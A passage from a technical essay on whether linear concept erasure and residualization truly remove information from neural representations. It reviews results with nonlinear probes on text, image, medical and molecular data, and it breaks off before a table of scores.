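The probe also has very little to recover. Steier's six composition features contain only five independent numbers, because the element fractions add up to one. The representations have between 128 and 1,008 activations, and each may respond to composition in a different nonlinear way. A probe needs only enough of these responses to determine the five numbers, which also give it average atomic mass, a weighted sum of the element fractions.

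For each molecule, the subtraction removes some combination of the same six vectors, one for each composition feature. In a representation of 128 activations, this leaves at least 122 independent directions unchanged. Those directions were already uncorrelated with composition, but they can still depend on it nonlinearly, and the subtraction doesn't remove that dependence.

### The Gaussian exception

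Residualization removes all information about z if z and the activations x are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. The average of x at each value of z then lies exactly on a straight line, and the spread around the line is the same everywhere. Subtracting this line leaves a residual that is independent of z, so no probe can recover z from it, apart from small traces due to estimating the line from a finite sample.

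A signal can survive linear removal even when the signal and the representation are each Gaussian. Let z be Gaussian with mean zero, and let x equal z or −z, depending on a fair coin toss. Then x is also Gaussian and has zero correlation with z, so residualization leaves it unchanged. But x and z always have the same absolute value, so a nonlinear probe can recover z up to its sign.

Composition and activations cannot be exactly jointly Gaussian, because element fractions lie between 0 and 1 and molecules contain whole numbers of atoms. If they were close to jointly Gaussian, linear removal would leave little composition signal to recover, but there is no general reason to expect a nonlinear network to produce such activations.

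Some methods extend linear removal by computing many nonlinear features of a representation with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and then erasing the concept linearly from those features. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this stops only probes that are linear in the new features. Here too, erasure would guarantee independence only if the features were approximately Gaussian.

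### Linear erasure in language models

Experiments on text and images show how much survives in practice. They mostly use three linear methods:

- INLP (Iterative Nullspace Projection) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats.
- R-LACE (Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure) searches for a projection that does the most damage to the best linear classifier that an opponent could train.
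- LEACE calculates its edit directly and changes the representation as little as possible while achieving linear guardedness.

These experiments are cleaner evidence of survival than Steier's mass experiment. Steier's subtraction uses the true composition of every molecule, including the test molecules, so it can add information about composition to the residual. Once fitted, INLP and LEACE compute the edited representation from the original representation alone, so any information about the concept that a probe recovers afterwards must have been in the original.

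Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tested LEACE on three text datasets. The first consists of GloVe word vectors for about 22,000 words labelled male-biased, female-biased or neutral. The second, Bias in Bios, contains about 399,000 short biographies labelled by gender and profession, which they represented with the language model BERT. The third, DIAL, contains 176,000 tweets in African-American or Standard American English, with dialect standing in for race. Their probe was a small neural network, and they averaged its accuracy over five runs.

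| Dataset and concept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after LEACE | Chance | Dimensions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, gender | 100.0% | 96.3% | 50.0% | 298 of 300 |
| Bias in Bios, gender | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% | 767 of 768 |
| DIAL, race | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50.0% | 299 of 300 |

LEACE barely affected the neural network on any of the three. The GloVe result is especially striking because the gender labels came from a single direction in the word vectors, yet after linear erasure the other directions still held enough information for a probe to classify nearly every word correctly.

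LEACE did make the concept harder for nonlinear probes to extract, though a probe with enough training data could overcome this. Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured minimum description length, which reflects how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. On the biographies, LEACE raised it from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits, while their own method, which targets nonlinear probes, raised it to about 192.

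The broadest evidence comes from *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), which reports 119 tests on text and images. The 39 text tests covered 13 language models (0.5 to 27 billion parameters) and three concepts: gender in Bias in Bios, response safety, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The probe was a two-layer neural network trained from scratch after each erasure.

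After LEACE, the probe was still 18.6 percentage points more accurate on average than always guessing the more common answer. It fell to that baseline in only 5 of the 39 tests. After INLP, the average gap was about 14 points, and the probe fell to the baseline in 8 tests. The INLP average somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Avitan and colleagues picked the round of INLP that left the probe closest to the baseline on the test data, subject to a limit on collateral damage.

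Results differ widely between the models included in the averages. On sycophancy, the probe scored 92.0% after LEACE in Mistral-7B, against a baseline of 55.1%, but it scored no better than the baseline in the three Qwen2.5 models.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* groups R-LACE with INLP and LEACE as a defence against linear probes only, and nothing in R-LACE's design would remove nonlinear traces. Saillenfest and Lemberger, Avitan and colleagues, and Akbari and colleagues did not evaluate R-LACE.

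### Differences in spread

Avitan and colleagues also tested whether differences in spread explain what survives. LEACE gives the two groups the same average representation, but one group can still vary more than the other. If an activation is −1 or 1 in one group and −3 or 3 in the other, both averages are zero and a linear probe fails. A decision tree can separate the groups perfectly by cutting at −2 and 2.

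To measure how much this matters, they followed LEACE with a second step that deletes the two directions in which the spread of the groups differs most. These are the neural network's average scores across the 13 language models:

| Concept | Baseline | After LEACE | After LEACE and the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

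For sycophancy, two directions accounted for nearly all the signal the probe could still recover, but for gender, almost three quarters of the excess accuracy remained, so most of the trace was in other directions or took a more complicated form. The kind of nonlinearity seems to vary from concept to concept, so it would be hard to design a removal method around just one kind.

In the formula at the start of this section, e averages zero at every value of z, but its spread can still depend on z. A flexible probe could then recover something about z even if g(z) were zero.

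### Linear erasure in an image model

The other 80 tests used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For each of 40 attributes, such as wearing lipstick or being bald, Avitan and colleagues ran two erasure tests, each with a different set of attributes to preserve.

Less of the concept survived here. After LEACE, the probe scored 6.4 points above the baseline on average, with 16 of the 40 attributes at the baseline. After INLP, it averaged 5.5 points above, with 26 at the baseline. For the attribute "attractive", though, the probe scored 15.3 points above the baseline after LEACE and up to 17.7 after INLP.

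These results don't show that image representations are more linear than text representations. Very few people in CelebA are bald, so always guessing "not bald" is already highly accurate and leaves a probe little room to do better. The image tests also used only 1,200 training images and 300 test images each, compared with 7,200 and 2,400 examples for text, and a nonlinear probe misses more of the signal when it has less training data.

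### A failed probe does not prove erasure

Akbari and colleagues give an example of how a probe can miss a concept that is still in the representation. Their method, Obliviator, trains a neural network to rewrite the representation so that it is statistically independent of the concept. It does this over many rounds, realigning the representation between rounds to make the useful information easier to keep.

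In one experiment, Akbari and colleagues used a single large rewriting network without the later rounds. Neural-network probes then performed at chance, which would normally count as successful erasure. But a support vector machine with a narrow kernel, which classifies an input mainly by its similarity to nearby training examples, reached about 80% on the same representations. After the realignment step reduced the number of dimensions, neural networks scored about as well as the kernel classifier. The concept had still been in the representations before realignment, but the first neural networks had failed to learn it.

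This case involved nonlinear removal, but probes can fail in the same way after linear removal. Avitan and colleagues' results for gender in Gemma-3-12B seem to include an example. Their neural network probe scored 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the baseline, and 60.6% after they deleted two more directions. Deleting directions cannot add information about gender, so the probe must have missed information that remained after LEACE.

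Scores at chance are therefore weaker evidence than scores above it. If a probe predicts a concept well on unseen data, the representation contains information about that concept, but a probe that scores at chance may just be the wrong kind or poorly trained. In the mass experiment, a low tree score would not have shown that a network's residual contained no information about composition.

Akbari and colleagues address this problem by reporting the best result from ten probes: three neural networks and seven kernel classifiers. On BERT representations, the best of five earlier methods, including INLP and several nonlinear ones, still left probe accuracy 8 points above chance for gender in Bias in Bios, and 9 and 12 points above chance for race in two sets of tweets. Obliviator reduced gender accuracy from 99.4% to about chance. They also tried random forests, which average many decision trees,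 and a deeper neural network, but neither recovered more than the original ten probes did.

### What fuller erasure costs

Removing nonlinear traces tends to remove useful information as well. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, shows the trade-off clearly because the researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep. It searches for a projection that gives the groups the same distribution, where LEACE only gives them the same average. These are the results on Bias in Bios, with LEACE applied first:

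| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no erasure) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 767 (LEACE only) | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Deleting one direction is enough to prevent any linear probe from recovering gender. Reducing a neural network's accuracy on gender to near the 53.5% baseline required deleting more than 600 directions, which also lowered profession accuracy by 14.5 points. We would expect this if traces of gender are spread across much of the representation.

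How much other information is lost depends largely on the erasure method. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, from October 2026, uses an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses the representation and a decoder network rebuilds it. The decoder also receives the person's gender as a separate input, so the encoder's output doesn't have to contain it, and training penalizes any dependence between that output and gender. This method left profession readable about three quarters of the time in the biographies. In the same study, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at only about 56% at about the same level of gender erasure, or 61% when it could use the profession labels during erasure.

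MANCE, the method that Avitan and colleagues propose, also appears to do little damage to other information. It repeatedly trains a neural network to detect the concept and nudges each representation in the direction that makes detection harder, but only along directions in which similar, unedited representations naturally vary. Its strongest version brought the probe to the baseline in 32 of the 39 text tests while lowering accuracy on the information they wanted to preserve by no more than 3 points. The evidence for complete removal is weaker than Akbari and colleagues' evidence for Obliviator, because Avitan and colleagues checked the result with only one kind of probe, a neural network much like the one that MANCE trains against. A kernel classifier might detect a signal that this probe missed.

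Any erasure method will lose some useful information when that information overlaps with the concept being removed. Akbari and colleagues varied this overlap in the DIAL tweets, using a task that classified tweets as happy or sad. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, lowering race accuracy to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, the same degree of erasure reduced sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%.

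A simulation in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* separates avoidable from unavoidable information loss during erasure. The simulated representations depended on a concept and three hidden numbers, the first of which was related to the concept by an adjustable amount. After erasure, a neural network could predict the concept no better than chance at any setting. It could still predict the second and third numbers almost perfectly, but its predictions of the first got steadily worse as the relationship grew stronger.

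The same limit would apply to molecules. Composition explains 39% of the variance in the HOMO-LUMO gap, so no probe could explain more than the remaining 61% from a representation that was truly independent of composition. For polarizability, where composition explains 87%, the limit would be 13%. A low score after complete removal might therefore be due more to how much of the property composition explains than to what the network learned.

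Researchers also could not directly replace residualization with any of these methods, because composition is a set of several numbers that vary together. LEOPARD needs a concept that divides the inputs into groups, MANCE's published version handles concepts with two values, and the autoencoder's guarantees assume a concept with separate categories.

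## How subtraction can add the signal back

The nonlinear traces described so far were already in the activations before the subtraction. In the z³ example, the activation alone determined z. But subtraction can also add information about z that the activation never had. The residual r = x − (a + bz) is computed using z, so it depends on each item's own value of z as well as its activation. A linear probe cannot use the added information, but a flexible probe sometimes can.

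### Sixteen items

Take 16 items, four at each value of z from 0 to 3. A single activation x is 1 for two of the items at z = 0, one at z = 1, three at z = 2 and two at z = 3. It is 0 for the rest.

This activation predicts z very poorly. Items with x = 1 have an average z of 1.625, and items with x = 0 have an average of 1.375. No probe given x can do better than predicting these two averages, which gives an R² of 0.0125.

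The mean of x is 0.5 and the mean of z is 1.5. Least squares gives a slope of 1/20 = 0.05 and a constant of 0.5 − 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.425.

| z | Items with x = 1 | Items with x = 0 | Fitted value | Residual if x = 1 | Residual if x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.425 | 0.575 | −0.425 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.475 | 0.525 | −0.475 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | −0.525 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.575 | 0.425 | −0.575 |

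The activation has two values, but the residual has eight, and each occurs at only one value of z. A decision tree with three levels of splits can separate all eight and predict z exactly, so the best possible R² rises from 0.0125 to 1.

A linear probe still scores 0. Within both the x = 1 group and the x = 0 group, the residual falls by 0.05 each time z rises by 1. Over all 16 items, the changing mix of ones and zeros cancels this trend exactly. A tree can avoid the cancellation by first splitting at 0, which separates the two groups.

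The code is readable because the gap between the two values of x is 1, while the subtraction shifts them by amounts that differ by at most 0.15. The residual therefore reveals both x and z. A slope of 0.0005 would also produce eight distinct residuals. The code would disappear if the slope were exactly zero, which would happen if x were 1 for two items at every value of z.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With four equally likely values, z has 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing x removes 0.09 bits, and knowing r removes all 2.

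Measuring how much of the residual's variance z explains does not reveal this. Even with nonlinear effects included, z explains 12.5% of the variance of x and 11.4% of the variance of r. A researcher can find the code only by predicting z from the residual.

Spangher and colleagues subtracted known nuisance variables, such as length, from single-number scores. In seven of thirteen tasks, a nonlinear analysis still linked those variables to 2% to 11% of the residual's variance, compared with 20% to 57% of the score's variance before the subtraction. The smaller shares are reassuring, but they do not by themselves show that the removed variables are hard to predict from the residual.

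### New items get the same code

Testing on held-out items does not expose the problem. Suppose a researcher fits a and b on the 16 items and then applies them to a new item with z = 1 and x = 0. Its residual is 0 − 0.475 = −0.475, the same as for the training items with z = 1 and x = 0. Any new item whose combination of x and z appears in the training items gets one of the same eight residuals, so the tree predicts its z correctly, even if x and z are unrelated among the new items.

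Fitting the coefficients separately in each fold does not help either, because the researcher still uses each test item's own z to calculate its residual. This subtraction can add information about z to the residual, which the probe can then recover.

This can happen even when the activation has no real connection to z, because chance almost always produces a slightly nonzero slope in a finite sample. In this example, any nonzero slope that keeps the residuals distinct is enough.

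Real activations usually have smoother distributions than x does here. If x had a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, shifts that differ by at most 0.15 would be very hard to detect. So when the correlation is weak, a probe can recover the signal mainly if the activation's distribution has gaps, repeated values or sharp edges. A strong correlation produces larger shifts, which a probe may be able to detect without any of these features.

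### LEACE and Oracle LEACE

LEACE avoids this problem because, once fitted, it edits a representation without using the item's z:

x′ = x − M(x − μ)

where μ is the average representation and M is a fixed matrix. By the data processing inequality, a calculation based on x alone cannot increase the mutual information with z.

In the 16-item example, LEACE would replace every activation with the mean, 0.5. This would remove all information, not just information about z, because the representation has only one activation per item.

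EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, also describes a variant called Oracle LEACE, which requires the true value of z for every item it edits. Its formula is

x′ = x + Σ_xz Σ_zz⁺ (E[z] − z)

Here Σ_xz contains the covariances between the activations and the features in z, Σ_zz⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the features' covariance matrix, and E[z] is the mean of z. With one activation and one feature, this becomes x − b(z − mean of z), which is the ordinary residual plus the mean of x. Oracle LEACE is therefore ordinary residualization with the mean of the activations added back.

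EleutherAI proves that residualization is the smallest change to a representation that makes its covariance with z zero. It changes the representation no more than LEACE does, because it can use each item's z, although Steier treats LEACE as the optimal eraser and residualization as a simpler method that comes close. Access to z also allows residualization to add information.

EleutherAI warns that Oracle LEACE can increase the information about z that nonlinear methods can extract, and recommends against training deep neural networks on its output. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted z better than networks trained on the original data, though EleutherAI gives no figures.

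The group suspects that the method is most useful for editing the activations of a frozen model, which cannot adapt to the artifacts. Training on the residuals lets a probe adapt to these artifacts, so the warning applies to flexible probes even if the network being probed is frozen.

### Removing the target and then predicting it

In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens in practice. A confound is an unwanted variable related to both the features and the target. Confound leakage occurs when the subtraction meant to remove the confound instead adds information about it to the features. In their most extreme test, they used the target itself as the confound. They regressed each feature on the target, then trained a predictor to recover the target from the residuals.

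One dataset describes bank customers, and the task is to predict who will open a term deposit. A decision tree with at most two levels of splits reached an AUC of 0.75 on held-out customers. After the researchers subtracted the target from the features, the AUC rose to 0.98, even though the subtraction barely changed the features (their median correlation with the originals was 0.99).

A higher score could mean that the subtraction had uncovered useful information masked by the confound. To test this, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature among the customers before the subtraction, which left no useful information to uncover. The tree scored 0.48 on the shuffled features without the subtraction, about chance, and 0.99 with it.

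They then repeated the comparison on ten public datasets, five with categories to predict and five with numerical targets. These are the numbers of datasets on which subtracting the target meaningfully improved each nonlinear predictor:

| Predictor | Datasets with a higher score |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 8 of 10 |
| Random forest | 7 of 10 |
| Neural network | 7 of 10 |
| Support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel | 5 of 10 |

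Linear predictors did worse after the subtraction, as expected. With shuffled features, the nonlinear predictors again scored near chance before the subtraction and higher after it. Hamdan and colleagues did not test boosted trees, but these use the same kind of cuts as decision trees and random forests, so they probably have the same problem.

The target is the strongest possible confound, so the researchers also simulated weaker ones, with correlations to the target between 0.2 and 0.8. Random forests showed signs of leakage on five of the ten datasets for at least one of these strengths, and stronger correlations generally led to more leakage.

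### Rounding, skew and the number of features

A heart disease dataset shows how simply subtraction can encode the signal. Hamdan and colleagues used two yes-or-no features from patients' resting electrocardiograms. Before the subtraction, a decision tree needed 117 nodes to reach an average AUC of 0.74. Afterwards, a tree with five nodes, or two splits, reached 0.99.

Subtracting a two-valued target is the same as subtracting each group's mean. A feature that is 0 or 1 then has four possible residuals, two for patients with the disease and two for patients without it. If the group means are nearly equal, the same original value leaves only slightly different residuals in the two groups, but a tree can place a cut between them.

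A simulation by Hamdan and colleagues shows that a small change in the data can be enough for subtraction to add the signal back. When a yes-or-no feature was perfectly balanced between the two groups, subtracting the target gave an AUC of 0.50. After the researchers swapped two of the feature's values within each fold, the AUC was 0.52 without the subtraction and 1.00 with it. The slope was zero in the balanced case, and the swap made it slightly nonzero.

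Rounding can have the same effect. Hamdan and colleagues tried to predict a random numerical target from an unrelated, normally distributed feature. The predictor was much worse than guessing the mean both before the subtraction (R² about −1.1) and after it (R² about −1.0). When they rounded the feature to its first digit, R² rose from −0.08 before the subtraction to 0.70 after it. Ages, counts and questionnaire answers are also limited to certain values.

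Skewed features can leak the target even without rounding. In another simulation, the target was unrelated to all 100 features. After the subtraction, a random forest scored an R² of −0.04 with normally distributed features and 0.23 with skewed ones. The skewed features could not fall below zero, and the leak probably arises because the subtraction shifts this lower limit by a different amount for each value of the target. A very low residual is then possible for only some values.

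Leakage also increased with the number of skewed features. In a more typical setup, where a two-valued confound affected both the features and the target, the subtraction raised R² from −0.52 to −0.50 with one feature and from −0.02 to 0.18 with 100. A forest can combine the faint traces that subtraction adds to many features, just as it can combine traces that remain after subtraction.

Leakage can also depend on how the feature's distribution changes with z. Suppose an activation is 0 or 4 equally often when z = 0, and always 4 when z = 1. An activation of 4 can occur at either z, so the best possible R² for predicting z is 1/3 when the groups are the same size. Subtracting the group means leaves −2 or 2 when z = 0 and 0 when z = 1, so a decision tree can identify z exactly.

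Hamdan and colleagues found a less clear-cut version of this in a simulation with a continuous feature related to the target only through the confound. The subtraction moved one group's values into the gap between the other group's two peaks, and a decision tree's R² rose from 0.29 to 0.42. With the feature shuffled across all the items, R² after the subtraction was −0.01, so this check did not reveal the leak. They saw similar behaviour in a simplified version of a house-price dataset.

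### Diagnosing ADHD from speech

In these tests, the removed variable was usually the target itself, but in most real studies it is only correlated with the target, as composition is with the HOMO-LUMO gap. Hamdan and colleagues give a medical example that uses 6,016 speech features from recordings of 126 people, half of them diagnosed with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

A random forest identified ADHD with an AUC of 0.71. The researchers then subtracted four possible confounds from the features: age, sex, education and a depression score. The AUC rose to 0.86, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement in diagnosis.

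Most of the problem came from the depression score, which correlated at 0.61 with the ADHD diagnosis. Subtracting it alone gave an AUC of 0.91. When the researchers shuffled the speech features before the subtraction, the forest still reached an AUC of 0.84, although the features then contained no information about each person's own speech. The forest could diagnose people from the depression scores that the subtraction had added.

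All the speech features were continuous, so rounding did not cause the leak. Hamdan and colleagues attribute it to features that were not normally distributed. The list of the ten most important features changed completely after the subtraction, which suggests that the forest was using a different signal rather than detecting the same speech patterns more clearly.

Fitting the regressions only on people without ADHD, a common precaution in clinical research, did not solve the problem. With shuffled features, the subtraction still raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.79.

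### A score close to 0 or 1

The same thing seems to have happened in Weon and Kang's audit of automated text scores. They subtracted the part of each score that a ridge regression could predict from surface features. A random forest had to predict whether those features alone pointed to a positive label, and the subtraction raised its AUC on SNLI from 0.581 to 0.827.

The subtraction worked by the usual linear standard, reducing the difference between the average scores of flagged and unflagged examples from 0.250 to 0.007. The two groups' standard deviations were about as similar as before, so neither the averages nor the standard deviations explain the forest's improvement.

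The pattern appears when the examples are grouped by residual:

| Residual | Examples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| −1.10 to −0.50 | 319 | 93% |
| −0.50 to −0.15 | 878 | 26% |
| −0.15 to 0.15 | 196 | 27% |
| 0.15 to 0.50 | 532 | 88% |
| 0.50 to 1.10 | 475 | 35% |

The share of flagged examples falls, rises and falls again. A linear probe cannot fit this pattern, but a few thresholds can separate the bands.

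Weon and Kang suggest that the cause is saturation. More than 93% of the original scores were below 0.05 or above 0.95, so the score was nearly binary. If the surface features predict 0.7, the residual is about −0.7 when the score is near 0 and about 0.3 when it is near 1. Both values fall in bands where most examples are flagged. The 16-item code works the same way. Its activation is 0 or 1, and the amount subtracted depends on the removed variable.

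Saturation remains a hypothesis because only 6.5% of the scores were outside the two extremes, too few to repeat the test without saturated scores. The question-answering results are consistent with it. The scores there were not saturated, and the forest's AUC fell from 0.672 to 0.513 on WikiQA, from 0.750 to 0.595 on ASNQ and from 0.637 to 0.539 on TriviaQA. But those datasets also differ from SNLI in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of saturation.

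On SICK, another dataset of sentence pairs, the subtraction lowered the random forest's AUC from 0.929 to 0.895 but raised a neural network's from 0.874 to 0.939.

### Chest tubes in X-ray representations

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares LEACE and residualization on representations of 19,237 chest X-rays. A hospital might share these representations so that others can detect pneumothorax, which is air collecting around a lung. The representations might also reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, which is private information about their treatment.

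The researchers trained a neural network to detect chest tubes and measured its AUC among images with the same diagnosis, so that it got no credit for guessing from the diagnosis alone. They tested three image models on new patients:

| Image model | Original | After LEACE | After residualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.771 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.723 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.731 | 0.946 |

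LEACE made chest tubes harder to detect in all three cases. Residualization, which He and colleagues call orthogonalization, made them easier to detect than in the original representations. The analysis was exploratory because they ran it after their main experiment, but the increases of 0.066 to 0.142 were well outside the uncertainty from sampling patients.

Their explanation is that the subtraction also removes differences due to the diagnosis. About 88% of images with a chest tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without one. Suppose an activation is 1 for pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, and contains no other information about tubes. Residualization subtracts 0.88 if there is a tube and 0.11 if there is not:

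| Diagnosis | Residual with a tube | Residual without a tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| No pneumothorax | −0.88 | −0.11 |

Before the subtraction, the activation was the same for every patient with pneumothorax, but afterwards it differs between those with and without a tube. Across all the patients, the average residual is still zero both with and without a tube, so a linear probe can't detect the tubes.

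The difference within each diagnosis is 0.77, far larger than the shifts of 0.05 in the 16-item example. A flexible probe could detect a shift of 0.77 even if the activation varied continuously. This could matter for molecules, because many structural features are strongly correlated with composition. Subtracting composition from an activation that tracks one of these features would shift the activation by a large amount that depends on the molecule's formula.

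### The shuffled molecules

The molecular study itself provides some evidence of leakage. In the original version, Steier shuffled the rows of ANI-2x's representations, so molecules were paired with other molecules' activations. Boosted trees still scored an R² of 0.359. The twelve robustness checks in the revised version do not include this test.

Steier does not specify the target or whether the shuffling came before the projection. If the shuffling came first, the activations had no real connection to the molecules' composition, but the projection still used each molecule's true composition to calculate its residual. In that case, information about composition added by the subtraction would explain the score.

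The trees' positive score suggests that the shuffling came before the projection. If it had come after, each molecule would have had another molecule's residual, and the trees should have scored about zero or slightly below. A coding error, or a shuffle that moved the targets along with the activations, could also have produced a positive score.

How to interpret 0.359 also depends on the target. If the target was average atomic mass, the trees recovered much less than the 0.953 they scored on the unshuffled ANI-2x representations in the same version. If it was the HOMO-LUMO gap, 0.359 is close to the 39% of variance that a linear regression on composition explains, so the trees may have recovered most of the useful composition signal.

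ANI-2x could be especially prone to this kind of leak. It has more activations than any other network in the mass experiment, and some of its hand-designed functions respond only to particular elements. Those for fluorine, for example, should be exactly zero in a molecule without fluorine. After shuffling, such an activation would still be zero for most molecules. Wherever it was zero, the residual would be just the subtracted amount, which is a weighted sum of the composition features. Trees could recover composition from it fairly directly. Steier did not test this explanation.

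Even if the target was average atomic mass, subtracting 0.359 from 0.953 would not measure how much of the original score came from signal that survived. Shuffling leaves only chance correlations between activations and composition, so the subtraction shifts the shuffled activations much less than the real ones. The leak in the real residuals could be larger, or it could be unimportant because the original activations may already have contained nearly all the information about composition.

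Two further runs of the mass experiment would help separate the explanations, using the same folds and tree settings as the original:

- Erase composition from the real activations with LEACE, then train trees to predict average atomic mass. A high score would show that composition had survived linear removal.
- Shuffle the activations, residualize them on the molecules' true composition within each fold, then train trees on the same target. A score clearly above zero would show that the subtraction had added composition.

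If trees scored about as well after LEACE as after residualization, surviving traces would be enough to explain Steier's result. If they scored near zero after LEACE but high after residualization, the subtraction would probably be the cause. Steier has already applied LEACE to six of the networks and tested the results with ridge probes, so this comparison would mainly require training trees on those representations.

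## Control targets and other checks for inflated scores

A researcher often needs to know only whether a probe's score on the residual reflects structure, not how the probe recovered composition. Five checks can help, but each misses some problems.

| Check | What the researcher does | Clean result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control target | Trains the probe to predict a property that composition fixes | A score of about zero | Composition that this target doesn't depend on or this probe can't find |
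| Shuffling | Shuffles activations among molecules, subtracts composition, then trains the probe | A score of about zero | Traces that survived the subtraction, and some leaks |
| Ceiling | Compares the score with the share of variance that composition leaves unexplained | A score no higher than that share | Any inflation that stays below the ceiling |
| Comparison within a formula | Tests whether a probe can put isomers in order | Accuracy above the baseline | Inflation of scores across different formulas |
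| Random subspaces | Removes equally many random directions instead of composition | A much smaller drop than removing composition causes | Composition left in the residual |

### Control targets

The average atomic mass experiment is a control-target check. The probe needs the same residuals, folds and settings as in the main analysis. If it scores well above zero on this target, its other scores may be inflated.

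A score near zero for average atomic mass is less informative, because that average depends mostly on the share of hydrogen. Hydrogen has an atomic mass of about 1, while carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine are between 12 and 19. A probe could distinguish nitrogen-rich molecules from oxygen-rich ones and still predict average atomic mass poorly. Predicting each of the six composition features separately would be safer.

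Even that would cover only linear functions of z. In the earlier example where z is −1, 0 or 1 and the activation is z², the residual shows whether z is zero but not whether it is positive or negative. The best possible R² is 0 for predicting z and 1 for predicting z². A researcher who tried to predict only z would wrongly conclude that the residual contained no information about z.

Linear probes need nonlinear control targets too, because least squares guarantees that they score zero on linear ones. In the earlier z³ example, a linear probe scores 0 on z but 0.080 on z². The most it could score on z² is 0.082, the fraction of the variance of z² that a straight line in z leaves unexplained.

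For molecules, suitable nonlinear targets include total mass and the product of the carbon and oxygen fractions. Ridge regression can score above zero on these even if the code is correct, and its score indicates how much nonlinear composition signal a linear probe might pick up.

A control should include several probes, always including the one used for the main result, because no single probe is reliably the most sensitive. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, the nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3% on one set of tweets, compared with 52.9% for a neural network. On another set, the neural network did better, with 64.1% against 62.4%.

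It also helps to train the same probe on the activations before the subtraction and compare the scores. In Weon and Kang's audit, this comparison suggested that the subtraction was the source of the inflated score. It would be less useful for molecules if trees could already predict average atomic mass almost perfectly from the original activations, because the score would have little room to rise.

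### Shuffling before the subtraction

A researcher can test whether the subtraction itself adds the signal by shuffling the activations among the molecules before subtracting, as Hamdan and colleagues did with the ADHD data. A probe score above chance then suggests that the subtraction leaked the signal into the residuals.

The shuffled test has to use the same kind of probe as the result it checks. In the original version of the molecular study, a neural network scored well on ANI-2x's residuals, and Steier cited a shuffled test as evidence that the network had not simply fitted noise. But that test used ridge, which scored −0.003. The subtraction adds only weighted sums of the composition features, which ridge cannot exploit, so its score is weak evidence of what a neural network could do. Boosted trees scored well above zero on ANI-2x's shuffled representations.

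Researchers also have to choose what to shuffle. Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature separately, while Steier shuffled whole rows. Shuffling rows preserves the relationships between activations, so it may be better at detecting leaks that a probe can find only by combining activations.

Neither version can detect composition that survived the subtraction, because shuffling destroys that too. Both can also miss leaks that depend on how the activations vary with the removed variable. In Hamdan and colleagues' simulation with a two-peaked feature, ordinary shuffling missed the leak. They then shuffled the feature separately within each value of the confound, which preserved the relationship between the two. Subtraction now raised R² from 0.29 to 0.42, just as it had without shuffling. The right baseline for this version is the score before subtraction, because the shuffled feature still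 carries information about the confound.

They used ordinary shuffling in the rest of their study because shuffling within groups is impractical when few items share the same confound values, as happens with several confounds or a continuous one. Shuffling within groups suits QM9 better, since 1,931 of Steier's 2,000 molecules share a formula with at least one other. A researcher could therefore shuffle whole residuals among isomers.

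Shuffling residuals among molecules with the same formula would be especially useful for the HOMO-LUMO gap. It would break the link between each residual and its molecule's structure but keep any information about composition. If trees scored 0.60 on the original residuals and 0.35 after the shuffle, composition alone could account for more than half of the original score. If they scored about zero afterward, composition would probably have contributed little.

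Hamdan and colleagues say they know of no procedure that can definitively rule out confound leakage. Finding a leak also does not prove that the whole increase in a score is spurious, because the subtraction can both reveal information and leak it, and both effects can raise the score at the same time.

### A ceiling on the score

If the residual is independent of composition, the two cannot explain the same variance in a target, which limits any probe's score.

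Scale the target y to have a variance of 1. Let m be the best prediction of y from composition and h the best prediction from the residual. The covariance of each prediction with y equals the prediction's own variance, which is its R². If the residual is independent of composition, m and h have zero covariance. The variance of what both predictions leave unexplained cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ Var(y − m − h) = 1 − R²(composition) − R²(residual)

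and therefore

R²(residual) ≤ 1 − R²(composition)

A control target is the special case where composition explains everything and the ceiling is zero.

The bound also holds if m comes from a linear regression on composition. A more flexible predictor, such as boosted trees trained on the composition features, may explain more of the target and so give a lower ceiling. For a linear probe and a linear composition baseline, zero correlation is enough for the bound to hold, and correct residualization guarantees this on the data used for the fit. Held-out scores can exceed the bound slightly by chance.

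Steier's original version reported the scores below, supposedly from residuals. The ceilings beside them follow from the revised version's composition scores:

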